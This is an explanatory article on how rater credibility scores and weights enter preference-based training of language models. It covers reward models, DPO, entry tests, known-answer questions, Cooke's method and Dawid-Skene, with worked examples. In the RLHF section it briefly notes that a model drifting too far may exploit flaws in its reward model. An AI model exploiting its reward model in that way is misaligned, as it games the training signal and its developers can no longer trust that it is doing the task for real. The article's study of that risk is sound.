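# Reputation-weighted human feedback in AI training

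## How human ratings train a model, and where a rater's weight enters

Reputation-weighted human feedback is a way of training AI models in which some people's judgements count more than others'. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, have people compare the models' responses and then adjust the models toward the responses that people preferred. Research papers call these people raters, annotators or labelers. A developer can treat all raters alike or give each one a credibility score, a number meant to reflect how much to trust that rater's judgements. The developer can base the score on credentials, test results, past accuracy or agreement with other raters.

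A rater's reputation score affects a model only after the developer converts it into a weight, which sets how much the rater's judgement counts in training. Two developers may convert the same score into very different weights. Similar systems exist outside model training, notably Community Notes on the social network X, where users rate the explanatory notes that other users write under posts. Applying findings from one setting to the other requires justification.

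### From one comparison to a changed model

Ratings enter late in a language model's training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then usually on example answers written by people. Comparisons come next because, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

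The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on responses from many models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL responds "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources, and the rater prefers that response. Suppose five raters see the same pair. Three choose GPT-4's response, A, and two choose the other, B. One of those two believes Zuma is still president, and the other doesn't know who is president and likes a short answer.

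The developer has to combine the five votes into something that a training program can use. The simplest way is to take the majority, so that the comparison becomes a record of a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. With many such records the developer trains a reward model, often a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and response. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links rewards to votes:

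$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A \succ B$ means that a rater prefers A to B, $r$ gives the reward of a response to that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, to 95 percent. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any prediction.

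Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible under this formula. For a comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss (the penalty that training reduces) is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The loss is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the winner 3 points above the loser, and about 3.05 when it scores the winner 3 points below.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then responds to further prompts, the reward model scores those responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts too far may exploit flaws in the reward model. Raters take no part in this stage, so the reward model applies what it learned from the five votes to responses that none of the five people read.

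Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the same objective, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The best possible model $\pi^*$ under that objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

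In this expression $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference that the Bradley-Terry formula needs. What remains yields a loss in which the language model's own probabilities stand in for the rewards:

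$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The developer averages this over all comparisons and changes $\pi$ to reduce it. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the predicted chance that the winning response is preferred is 50 percent. If training doubles the probability of the winning response and halves that of the losing one, the bracket rises to about 1.39, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the predicted chance rises to about 53 percent.

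### Equal treatment is also a choice

Neither loss contains a term for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, and that ignoring real differences between raters can bias the estimated rewards.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares a 3-to-2 vote with a 5-to-0 vote. If the developer records only the winner of each vote as the label, the model trains on both in exactly the same way, and the two minority votes in the first have no effect.

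Suppose instead that the developer enters all five votes in the loss as separate records, and write $d$ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The 3-to-2 vote then contributes $-3\log\sigma(d) - 2\log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, or $d \approx 0.41$. Training on this comparison alone would stop there, with the model predicting that 60 percent of raters prefer A. After a 5-to-0 vote, the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so only the other comparisons and the end of training limit $d$. The same is true of the 3-to-2 vote if the label records only the winner. A soft label, which records the share of votes for each response, gives a loss that is smallest at the same $d$ as the five separate votes.

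Both procedures treat the five raters alike, but they produce different models. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the choice between them depends on what the votes are for. Keeping only the winning answer may be enough when disagreement is noise around a single standard, but not when the spread of opinion is what the model should learn. Jafari, Rust and colleagues observe in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) that averaging is the usual response to disagreement, but they object that it would erase coherent differences in clinical approach among the psychiatrists they studied.

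### Four places where raters become unequal

A developer can give some raters more influence than others by choosing whom to admit, how much work to give each rater, how to combine their votes, and how much weight each judgement has in the loss.

Excluding a rater is the same as giving their votes a weight of zero. If two of the three raters who chose A had failed an entry test, the vote on the South African president would have gone 2 to 1 for B. Excluding raters before they vote is also hard to undo, because a developer can later recompute the labels under other weights only from votes it collected and kept.

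The share of work is easier to overlook. Where a single rater judges each comparison, someone who handles 400 out of 1,000 supplies 40 percent of the votes, although every vote formally has a weight of one. Some methods steer the work on purpose, and Liu and colleagues review them under the name of teacher selection. Such methods commonly give each rater a number $c$ that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula:

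$$P(A \succ B \mid x, \text{rater}) = \sigma\big(c\,[\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)\,]\big)$$

When one response's reward is higher by 1, a rater whose $c$ is 3 picks that response 95 percent of the time, a rater whose $c$ is 1 picks it 73 percent of the time, and a rater whose $c$ is 0 picks it 50 percent of the time. The selection program searches for the comparison and the rater whose vote would add the most information about the rewards. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, the information in a vote grows with the square of $c$, so one vote from the rater at 3 gives as much information as nine from the rater at 1. Many of these methods assume that a person is equally reliable on every subject, which is doubtful because someone can know South African politics and no chemistry.

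When several people judge the same comparison, their votes can have different weights. If three people with a weight of 0.5 each choose A and two with a weight of 0.9 each choose B, B wins by 1.8 to 1.5. Huang and colleagues estimate raters' reliability from their votes and use it to infer the most probable label, which may differ from the majority's choice.

The remaining place is the training loss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the plainest version for a reward model:

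$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \mathrm{Reliability}_a \cdot \mathcal{L}_a$$

The sum runs over the raters, and $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the loss from rater $a$'s own judgements. Doubling a rater's multiplier changes the total in the same way as entering each of their comparisons twice, and a multiplier of zero excludes them. With a small positive multiplier, a vote for B still pulls the model toward B, but more weakly. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that learns such reliabilities during training. For the 227 raters in the MultiPref preference dataset, most of the values were close to 1, but a persistent tail of raters had lower values, and the method discounts their votes. This spread shows how the method sorts raters, but it does not by itself establish that those in the tail were careless.

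Papers use different scales for weights, so a weight is hard to interpret without knowing its scale. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), each comparison has a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the label matches the true preference. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 1/2 makes the comparison uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label.

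Inequalities between raters that arise at different points in the process also multiply. If one rater receives twice as many comparisons as a colleague and has a loss multiplier of 0.9 to the colleague's 0.5, the first rater has 3.6 times the colleague's weight in the total. Huang and colleagues use the same reliability estimates to help pick the winning response and to help set how much the comparison counts, so an error in the estimates affects both.

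### What developers disclose

The large developers disclose little about which of these tools they use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred indicators, each for a flagship model chosen as of May 2025. The companies averaged 31 percent on the twelve indicators about how a company acquires its training data. On these, IBM scored 100 percent, Google and Meta 33, Anthropic 25, OpenAI 8 and xAI 0.

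Three of those twelve concern newly made human data: its main sources, the instructions given to workers, and their pay, location and protections. None of the hundred covers how a developer scores raters or weights their votes, so IBM could earn its full marks without disclosing this. The entry for OpenAI's model o3 in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* mentions data from "human trainers" but has "Not disclosed" under all three headings. The documents where readers would look for such details are sometimes late or missing. Stanford (2025) noted that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its model card and report for Gemini 2.5 after significant delay.

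Research papers also have reporting gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025 often underreport raters' pay, demographics, training and quality control. It cautions that the lack of a report is not evidence that the practice was missing, and the same caution applies to companies. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no figures for agreement between raters. Coyne finds that developers' reasons for their choices are often partial, implicit or absent.

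Coyne discusses two historical accounts of rater selection, both from 2022. For InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI compared applicants' judgements with those of its own researchers and used 75 percent agreement as a soft cutoff. Anthropic used the same general training method but did not filter its workers on agreement. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned a small number who supplied very poor data.

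None of these sources contains a developer's formula for weighting raters. A developer may still have published one, because the index stops at models from May 2025 and does not cover such formulas. The formulas of Huang and colleagues and of *RE-PO* come from research papers, and neither is evidence of what a company does with a commercial model.

Whether a developer should weight raters at all depends on whether a rating is a judgement, which can be mistaken, or a statement of what the rater wants. According to Coyne, the literature rarely makes this question explicit. A credibility score might catch the error of the rater who thought Zuma was still president. But the rater who likes short answers made no error, and giving her a lower weight would only make the model less responsive to people who share her taste.

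## Scores from credentials, entry tests and questions with known answers

A developer can gather evidence about a rater without consulting other raters. This evidence can be a degree or licence, a pass on an entry test, or the rater's answers to questions for which the developer already has an accepted answer.

### Credentials

An identity check confirms who is behind an account, but a verified person can still be a careless rater. A degree or licence shows that someone completed training and satisfied examiners, usually in work quite unlike comparing two chatbot responses, and the developer has to check that it is genuine. Promotion to reviewer may favour raters who judge as the people deciding promotions do.

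More experienced people can show better judgement on questions with checkable answers. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which the expert-judgement researchers Cooke and Goossens compared teachers and students at a technical training institution. On technical questions, the teachers were significantly better at estimating the answers and at judging their own uncertainty.

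Jafari and colleagues studied mental health, a field with fewer checkable answers. They wrote prompts in which imaginary users described problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and collected 360 responses, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, giving 8,640 scores in all. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, and they didn't know which model each response came from.

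The main measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters and random error. Researchers commonly treat values under 0.40 as poor. A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when raters agree less than chance would predict.

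| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, mean of three raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
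| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Across all factors, the figure for one rater was 0.269, so only about 27 percent of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. Agreement was poor even on correctness, the most factual of the factors. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicidal thoughts than about responses on ADHD. The paper's text describes suicide as the most divisive subject, although its table shows very slightly more disagreement about hallucinations.

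The boundaries factor covers whether a response makes clear what an AI system can't do and when the user needs a professional. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Rater A gave a 4 to 170 responses, and C gave a 2 to 163 of those. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which neither rater thought right. C said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, because a rater can't know how isolated a user is or whom else the user might consult. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another.

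Jafari and colleagues argue that more training or discussion wouldn't remove these differences. Their evidence is strongest for boundaries, where C's scores follow a stated rule. But the written scale describes a 4 as including a "clear role statement", so C may have read the scale more literally than A. In that case, better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

The scores for harm are harder to interpret. On the written scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, yet the paper treats C's high averages of 4.73 and 4.78 as a sign that C saw the most harm. If C followed the scale, C thought the responses were nearly harmless, and the paper is wrong to describe C as the strictest rater throughout.

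Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so how often they would have agreed with themselves is unknown. They gave scores rather than comparisons, and poor agreement on scores needn't mean equally poor agreement in the comparisons that train a reward model. If C always scored a point lower than A, for example, the two would still choose the same winner from every pair.

All three psychiatrists hold the licence, so a credibility score based on it would give them equal standing and couldn't help a developer choose between A's 4 and C's 2. The study had no unlicensed raters, so it doesn't show that a licence is worthless. Psychiatrists may well notice dangerous advice that other people would miss, which is a good reason to admit them to the task, but the licence doesn't measure how reliably each of them will do it.

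### Entry tests

An entry test measures a person's ability on the tasks it includes. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave ten people with university degrees a 20-item test of rational reasoning and grouped them by score. The participants then judged, in two rounds, whether GPT-4 had answered 25 multiple-choice reasoning questions correctly. The high-scoring group gave the same verdict in both rounds on 92 percent of the answers, compared with 45 percent for the low-scoring group. High scorers disagreed with an expert's labels 8 percent of the time, and low scorers 34 percent.

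On this basis the paper recommends entry tests and reliability weights, but ten people are too few to support a general recommendation. The paper also doesn't give the size of each group, and its results section mentions "legal experts", who don't appear in the description of the method. The 45 percent is odd too, because people who flipped a coin for every verdict would repeat themselves about half the time. Both the test and the task consisted of reasoning questions, so the experiment can't show whether the test would find good judges of tone or of medical advice.

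One psychology PhD student wrote all the expert labels. If the student had made a mistake on 2 of the 25 items, a rater who got everything right would have shown an 8 percent deviation, the same as the average of the high-scoring group. Alsagheer and colleagues defend comparing raters with an expert because reasoning questions have correct answers, which is fair for this task. In preference work, agreement with an expert may only mean that the rater and the expert have similar tastes. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's agreement cutoff for InstructGPT.

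### Known-answer questions

Known-answer questions let the developer keep testing raters during the job. The developer mixes comparisons that have an accepted answer in with the ordinary ones and records how each rater does on them. The item about the South African president would qualify because anyone can check who holds the office. However, the developer would have to retire it when the president changes, and a wrong answer wouldn't show whether the rater was misinformed or just liked the shorter response.

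The developer first has to choose questions with known answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) require that the answer be as certain as possible and that the item look like the rest of the work. A comparison on which careful people split evenly is unsuitable because the developer can't tell a considered choice from a random one. In one of their examples of an unsuitable item, the prompt asks for the history of the bed and the two responses give much the same account.

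Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to find comparisons that can serve as questions with known answers. For each comparison, the reward model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the first response is better. The certainty is $2\,|\hat p - \tfrac12|$, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete confidence. The developer keeps the comparisons with the highest certainty, and human experts can then remove bad ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this on six datasets that already had labels. Among the 10 percent of comparisons with the highest certainty, the reward model's prediction matched the label more than 90 percent of the time in most of the datasets. The labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so the match there doesn't show agreement with human judgments.

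The next step is to hide the test questions, since raters who recognise them can answer only those carefully. Surveys often use a cruder check, a line that tells the reader which option to select. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared the two methods on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Ninety people each picked the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were tests. For half the people, the tests looked like ordinary items. The others saw the same two items with an added line that said it was an attention check and told them which response to select.

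With the hidden tests, people who passed both got 92.2 percent of the other seven items right, and people who failed at least one got 81.1 percent, a gap of 11.1 points. With the announced tests, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent, a gap of 7.0 points. This is weak evidence that hidden tests better separate careful raters from careless ones, because the two gaps differ by less than a third of one question per person. In addition, one of the announced tests, as printed in the paper, told people to select a response that explains how to humiliate a former partner online, so a conscientious rater looking for the safer response might have failed it.

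### Eighteen right out of twenty

Scoring looks easy, since the developer only has to divide the number of right answers by the number of questions. A rater who gets 18 out of 20 has an observed accuracy of 90 percent. But twenty answers leave a lot of room for luck, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to express how much:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

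Here $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy, $n$ is the number of questions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. The rater is almost certainly not guessing, since only about one in 5,000 people answering by coin flip would get 18 or more right. But the interval is too wide to tell whether the rater is mediocre or excellent.

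A test can also rank equally good raters differently by luck. If 100 raters would each get 85 percent right in the long run, about four would answer every question correctly on a 20-question test, and about seven would get 14 or fewer right.

A developer can reduce the effect of luck with a prior, a starting assumption about every rater. If people in the pool usually get about 80 percent right, the developer can start each newcomer with ten imaginary answers, eight of them right, and then add the real ones. A rater who gets $k$ of $n$ real answers right has a smoothed score of $(k+8)/(n+10)$.

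| Right answers | Observed accuracy | 95% Wilson interval | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 34–100% | 83% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% | 85% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% | 87% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% | 89% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% | 90% |

Without the prior, a newcomer with two right answers out of two would outrank someone with 180 out of 200. The developer chooses the number of imaginary answers, and a large number keeps everyone's score near the average for a long time. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a few dozen to a hundred known-answer questions, partly because raters can more easily game a small set.

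A single score may also not show that a rater knows one subject better than another. Suppose the twenty questions were split evenly between politics and chemistry, and the rater got all ten right in politics and eight right in chemistry. The interval is 72 to 100 percent for politics and 49 to 94 percent for chemistry. The chemistry record alone hardly rules out guessing, and the intervals overlap so much that the difference in scores may be due to chance.

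*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) measured this trade-off using panels of language models instead of people. The models answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and each model's answers were weighted by its results on test questions. With five test questions per subject, separate weights for each subject were slightly less accurate than one overall weight per model (85.85 against 86.52 percent). With fifty per subject, separate weights were slightly more accurate (87.42 against 86.78 percent). When raters have short records, a developer can compromise by using each rater's results in other subjects as the prior for their score in a given subject.

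### When no response is truly better

Many comparisons have no accepted answer, and people differ on which response they prefer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask in *How Humans Help LLMs* how a company could detect careless work on such comparisons. In their model, a rater pays attention to each comparison with probability $\eta$. An attentive rater prefers the first response with probability $p$, the share of the population that prefers it, and an inattentive rater chooses each response with probability 1/2. The company might want to distinguish a rater who is attentive 95 percent of the time from one who is attentive 80 percent of the time or less.

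It could have an expert label some of the same comparisons. If the expert prefers the first response with probability $p_e$, the rater and the expert agree with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 2\eta\,(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12).$$

If the population splits 60 to 40 on a comparison and the expert's preferences follow the same split, a rater who is always attentive agrees with the expert 52 percent of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees 50 percent of the time. With a 95 to 5 split, the attentive rater would agree 90.5 percent of the time. Expert checks therefore work well only where one response is clearly more popular.

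Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many checks an ideal test would need on four preference datasets. On three of them, the test needed between 100 and 500 checks to reduce the risk of misjudging a rater to a reasonable level. It needed far fewer on the fourth, Skywork, where most preferences are clear. If a rater does 1,000 comparisons a week and experts check several hundred of them, the company might as well have the experts do the rating, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

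The paper's alternative is to show the rater some comparisons twice. The rater gives the same answer both times with probability $\tfrac12 + \eta(1-\delta)/2$, where $\eta$ is the share of the time the rater is attentive and $\delta$ is the chance that even an attentive rater guesses. With $\delta$ at 0.02, a rater who is always attentive repeats 99 percent of answers, and one who is attentive 80 percent of the time repeats 89 percent. This probability doesn't depend on how opinion is split in the population. In the paper's calculations, this check beat expert labels over a wide range of sample sizes, most clearly on the PKU dataset, where opinion is most evenly divided.

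The calculations depend on assumed values of $\delta$. A careful person is more likely to waver between two nearly equal responses, so $\delta$ may be highest in the datasets where the calculated advantage is greatest. Raters can also be consistent but inaccurate. The rater who believes that Zuma is still president would choose the same response twice, and so would someone who always picks the longer response or remembers the earlier answer. In the model, careless raters choose at random, so it can't be used to detect these people.

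### Paying for careful work

Both 2025 papers, which share several authors, analyse how a company could tie raters' pay to these checks. They assume that a rater likes money, dislikes effort and decides how careful to be after seeing the pay scheme. The company wants careful work but observes only the test results. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure care as the probability that the rater pays attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues also allow care to be measured as a multiplier between 0 and 1 on the reward difference, like the number $c$ in methods that select raters. In their scheme, the company estimates a rater's care as the level that makes the rater's test answers most probable, and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a threshold.

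The more test questions there are, the more safely a rater can reduce their care to a level just above the bonus threshold, so some risk of missing the bonus remains. If raters did not adjust their care in response to the scheme, adding questions would very quickly remove any doubt about who deserves the bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, for a given level of care, the variance of the bonus result can fall no faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of test questions.

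Liu, Wang and colleagues derive the same rate for the company's loss, compared with an ideal case in which it could observe care directly. If pay instead rises steadily with the share of checks that the rater passes, the loss falls in proportion to $1/n$, and they prove that no scheme makes it fall faster. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to 25 percent of its earlier level under steadily rising pay, but only to about 44 percent under a bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that steadily rising pay gives the company less control over the minimum level of care.

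These results hold for raters who dislike risk. For a rater indifferent to risk, a suitable steady scheme has no loss, however few checks there are. The Prolific trial doesn't show whether real people work more carefully for a bonus, because it offered everyone the same bonus, worth half the base payment.

### Cooke's method and its critics

Analysts used test questions to weight experts long before RLHF. In Cooke's Classical Model, from 1991, experts first answer seed questions whose answers are known to the organiser but not to them. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), analysts turn to such methods when data are scarce or the questions concern the future. For each seed question, the expert usually gives three values, chosen so that the expert sees a 5 percent chance that the true answer lies below the lowest, a 50 percent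 chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance that it lies below the highest.

The three values create four ranges, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in them. The calibration score is the p-value of a test that compares the actual counts with these. If $s_i$ is the share of true answers in range $i$, $p_i$ is its stated probability and $N$ is the number of seed questions, then

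$$C = P\Big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 give a score of about 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might get 4, 6, 6 and 4, which gives about 0.006. Four more surprises in twenty questions have cut the score a hundredfold. A separate information score favours narrow ranges, so that experts can't succeed by making all their ranges enormous. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight in the combined forecast.

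Cooke's method thus favours experts who know how uncertain they are. A choice between A and B does not show how confident the rater is, so a developer who wanted to use Cooke's scoring would also have to ask raters for their confidence.

Researchers disagree about whether these weights do better than a plain average. Cooke and Goossens compared Cooke's weights, equal weights and the best expert alone in 45 cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that they judged the results by the product of calibration and information, which also sets Cooke's weights, and used the same seed questions for both. Weights tend to look good on the questions used to set them. A fairer test would set the weights on some seed questions and measure the results on others, but that leaves fewer questions for each purpose.

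Short records are a problem here too. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions can't establish whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Equal weights avoid this uncertainty because nobody has to estimate them. Other critics object that the weights depend heavily on the choice of seed questions and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts may gain by reporting something other than their real beliefs.

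Seed questions, the ones with known answers, are also often related, a problem that *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* examines. Its correction in effect counts fewer questions. If twenty related questions carried only as much information as ten unrelated ones, 18 right answers would support an interval of 60 to 98 percent for a rater's accuracy, instead of 70 to 97.

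The 45 cases don't establish that Cooke's weights help on new questions, which is what a developer would need them for. The objections don't establish that equal weights are better, but they do give a developer good reason to test any weights on questions that weren't used to set them.

### The developer's opinions and the problem of easy questions

A known answer is whatever answer the developer accepts. This hardly matters for the name of a president, but on safety or tone the accepted answer may be an opinion, and the score then measures agreement with that opinion. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed on 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4 for boundaries, so if a developer had adopted either one's scores as the known answers, the other would have failed on those 163.

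In a milder case from the Prolific trial, an ordinary item asks for ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One response says that no legal workaround exists. The other lists options such as public-domain works and fair dealing, but also mentions doing without the owner's permission. The trial counted only one response as right. It told raters to pick the safer response, but that instruction identifies the right answer only for raters who agree on what safety requires.

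Using a reward model to choose the questions makes this problem harder to notice. The model learned from earlier raters' choices, so new raters pass most easily if they judge as those raters did.

Developers who want certain answers also tend to choose easy questions. For the two hidden tests on Prolific, a reward model put the probability of the accepted answer above 99.99 percent. Such questions can expose raters who aren't reading, but they do little to separate good raters from very good ones. Suppose one rater gets 99 percent of easy questions and 85 percent of hard ones right, while another gets 98 percent and 65 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer would need about 70 hard questions for each rater, or about 2,300 easy ones. But hard questions tend to have less certain answers, so a developer who relies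 on them is more likely to penalise raters for a reasonable difference of opinion.

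## Scores inferred from raters' agreement and consistency

A developer with no accepted answers can still score raters by how much they agree with one another. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem in doing this. The developer needs to know which raters are good to weight their votes and find the most probable labels, but it needs the labels to tell which raters are good. Majority voting avoids the problem by treating all raters as equally good, but it fails when one expert works among novices who all make the same mistake.

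### The Dawid-Skene method

The standard solution comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses the original data, in which five anaesthetists used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery. One of them rated every patient three times, several weeks apart.

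The method gives each rater a table of error rates, with a row for each possible true label and a column for each possible vote. The table can show biases that a single accuracy figure would miss. For example, a rater who favors whichever response comes first might be right 95 percent of the time when the first response is better and only 60 percent of the time when the second is. Huang and colleagues apply the method to comparisons of chatbot responses and also allow ties, so a rater who avoids taking sides has high numbers in the tie column.

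The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters. Write $v_{ij}$ for rater $j$'s vote on comparison $i$, $e_j(t,k)$ for the probability that rater $j$ votes $k$ when the true label is $t$, and $p_t$ for the share of comparisons whose true label is $t$. The probability that comparison $i$ has the true label $t$ is then

$$g_i(t) = \frac{p_t \prod_j e_j(t, v_{ij})}{\sum_s p_s \prod_j e_j(s, v_{ij})}.$$

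The products run over the raters who judged the comparison. With these probabilities, the algorithm recalculates every rater's table:

$$e_j(t,k) = \frac{\sum_i g_i(t)\,\mathbf{1}[v_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i g_i(t)}.$$

The sums run over the comparisons that rater $j$ judged, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The algorithm also resets $p_t$ to the average of $g_i(t)$, then estimates the labels again.

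Suppose three raters have estimated accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, regardless of which response is better, and they vote A, B and B. Before the votes, A and B are equally likely to be better. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the algorithm picks A even though two of the three raters voted for B.

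It then marks the raters against this uncertain label. Rater 1 earns 0.8 of a right answer, and raters 2 and 3 earn 0.2 each. Say the three have judged ten comparisons:

| Votes | Comparisons | Probability that rater 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 6 | 0.95 |
| Only rater 2 dissents | 1 | 0.90 |
| Only rater 3 dissents | 1 | 0.90 |
| Only rater 1 dissents | 2 | 0.80 |

Adding up the marks gives rater 1 a new accuracy of 0.91 and the other two 0.71 each. With these figures and the prior odds still even, the probability of A in the disputed comparison falls from 0.80 to 0.63. After one more round it is 0.46, so the algorithm now favours B. Once the numbers stop changing, rater 1 has an accuracy of 0.76, the other two have 0.89 each, and the probability of A is about 0.05.

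Raters 2 and 3 agreed with each other on eight of the ten comparisons, and each agreed with rater 1 on only seven. That small difference was enough to overturn the starting estimates. Ten comparisons are far too few for real use, but ten thousand would provide the same kind of evidence, a record of which raters agree with each other.

Raykar and colleagues start the algorithm with the share of votes that each label received. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before. But the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so they suggest running it from several starting points.

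### What the method assumes

Dawid-Skene assumes that every comparison has a true answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they mean the hidden label as a statistical summary of the votes rather than as the one correct answer. This interpretation does not change the calculation. If most raters like long responses, the method counts a preference for short ones as error and gives raters who hold it a low accuracy.

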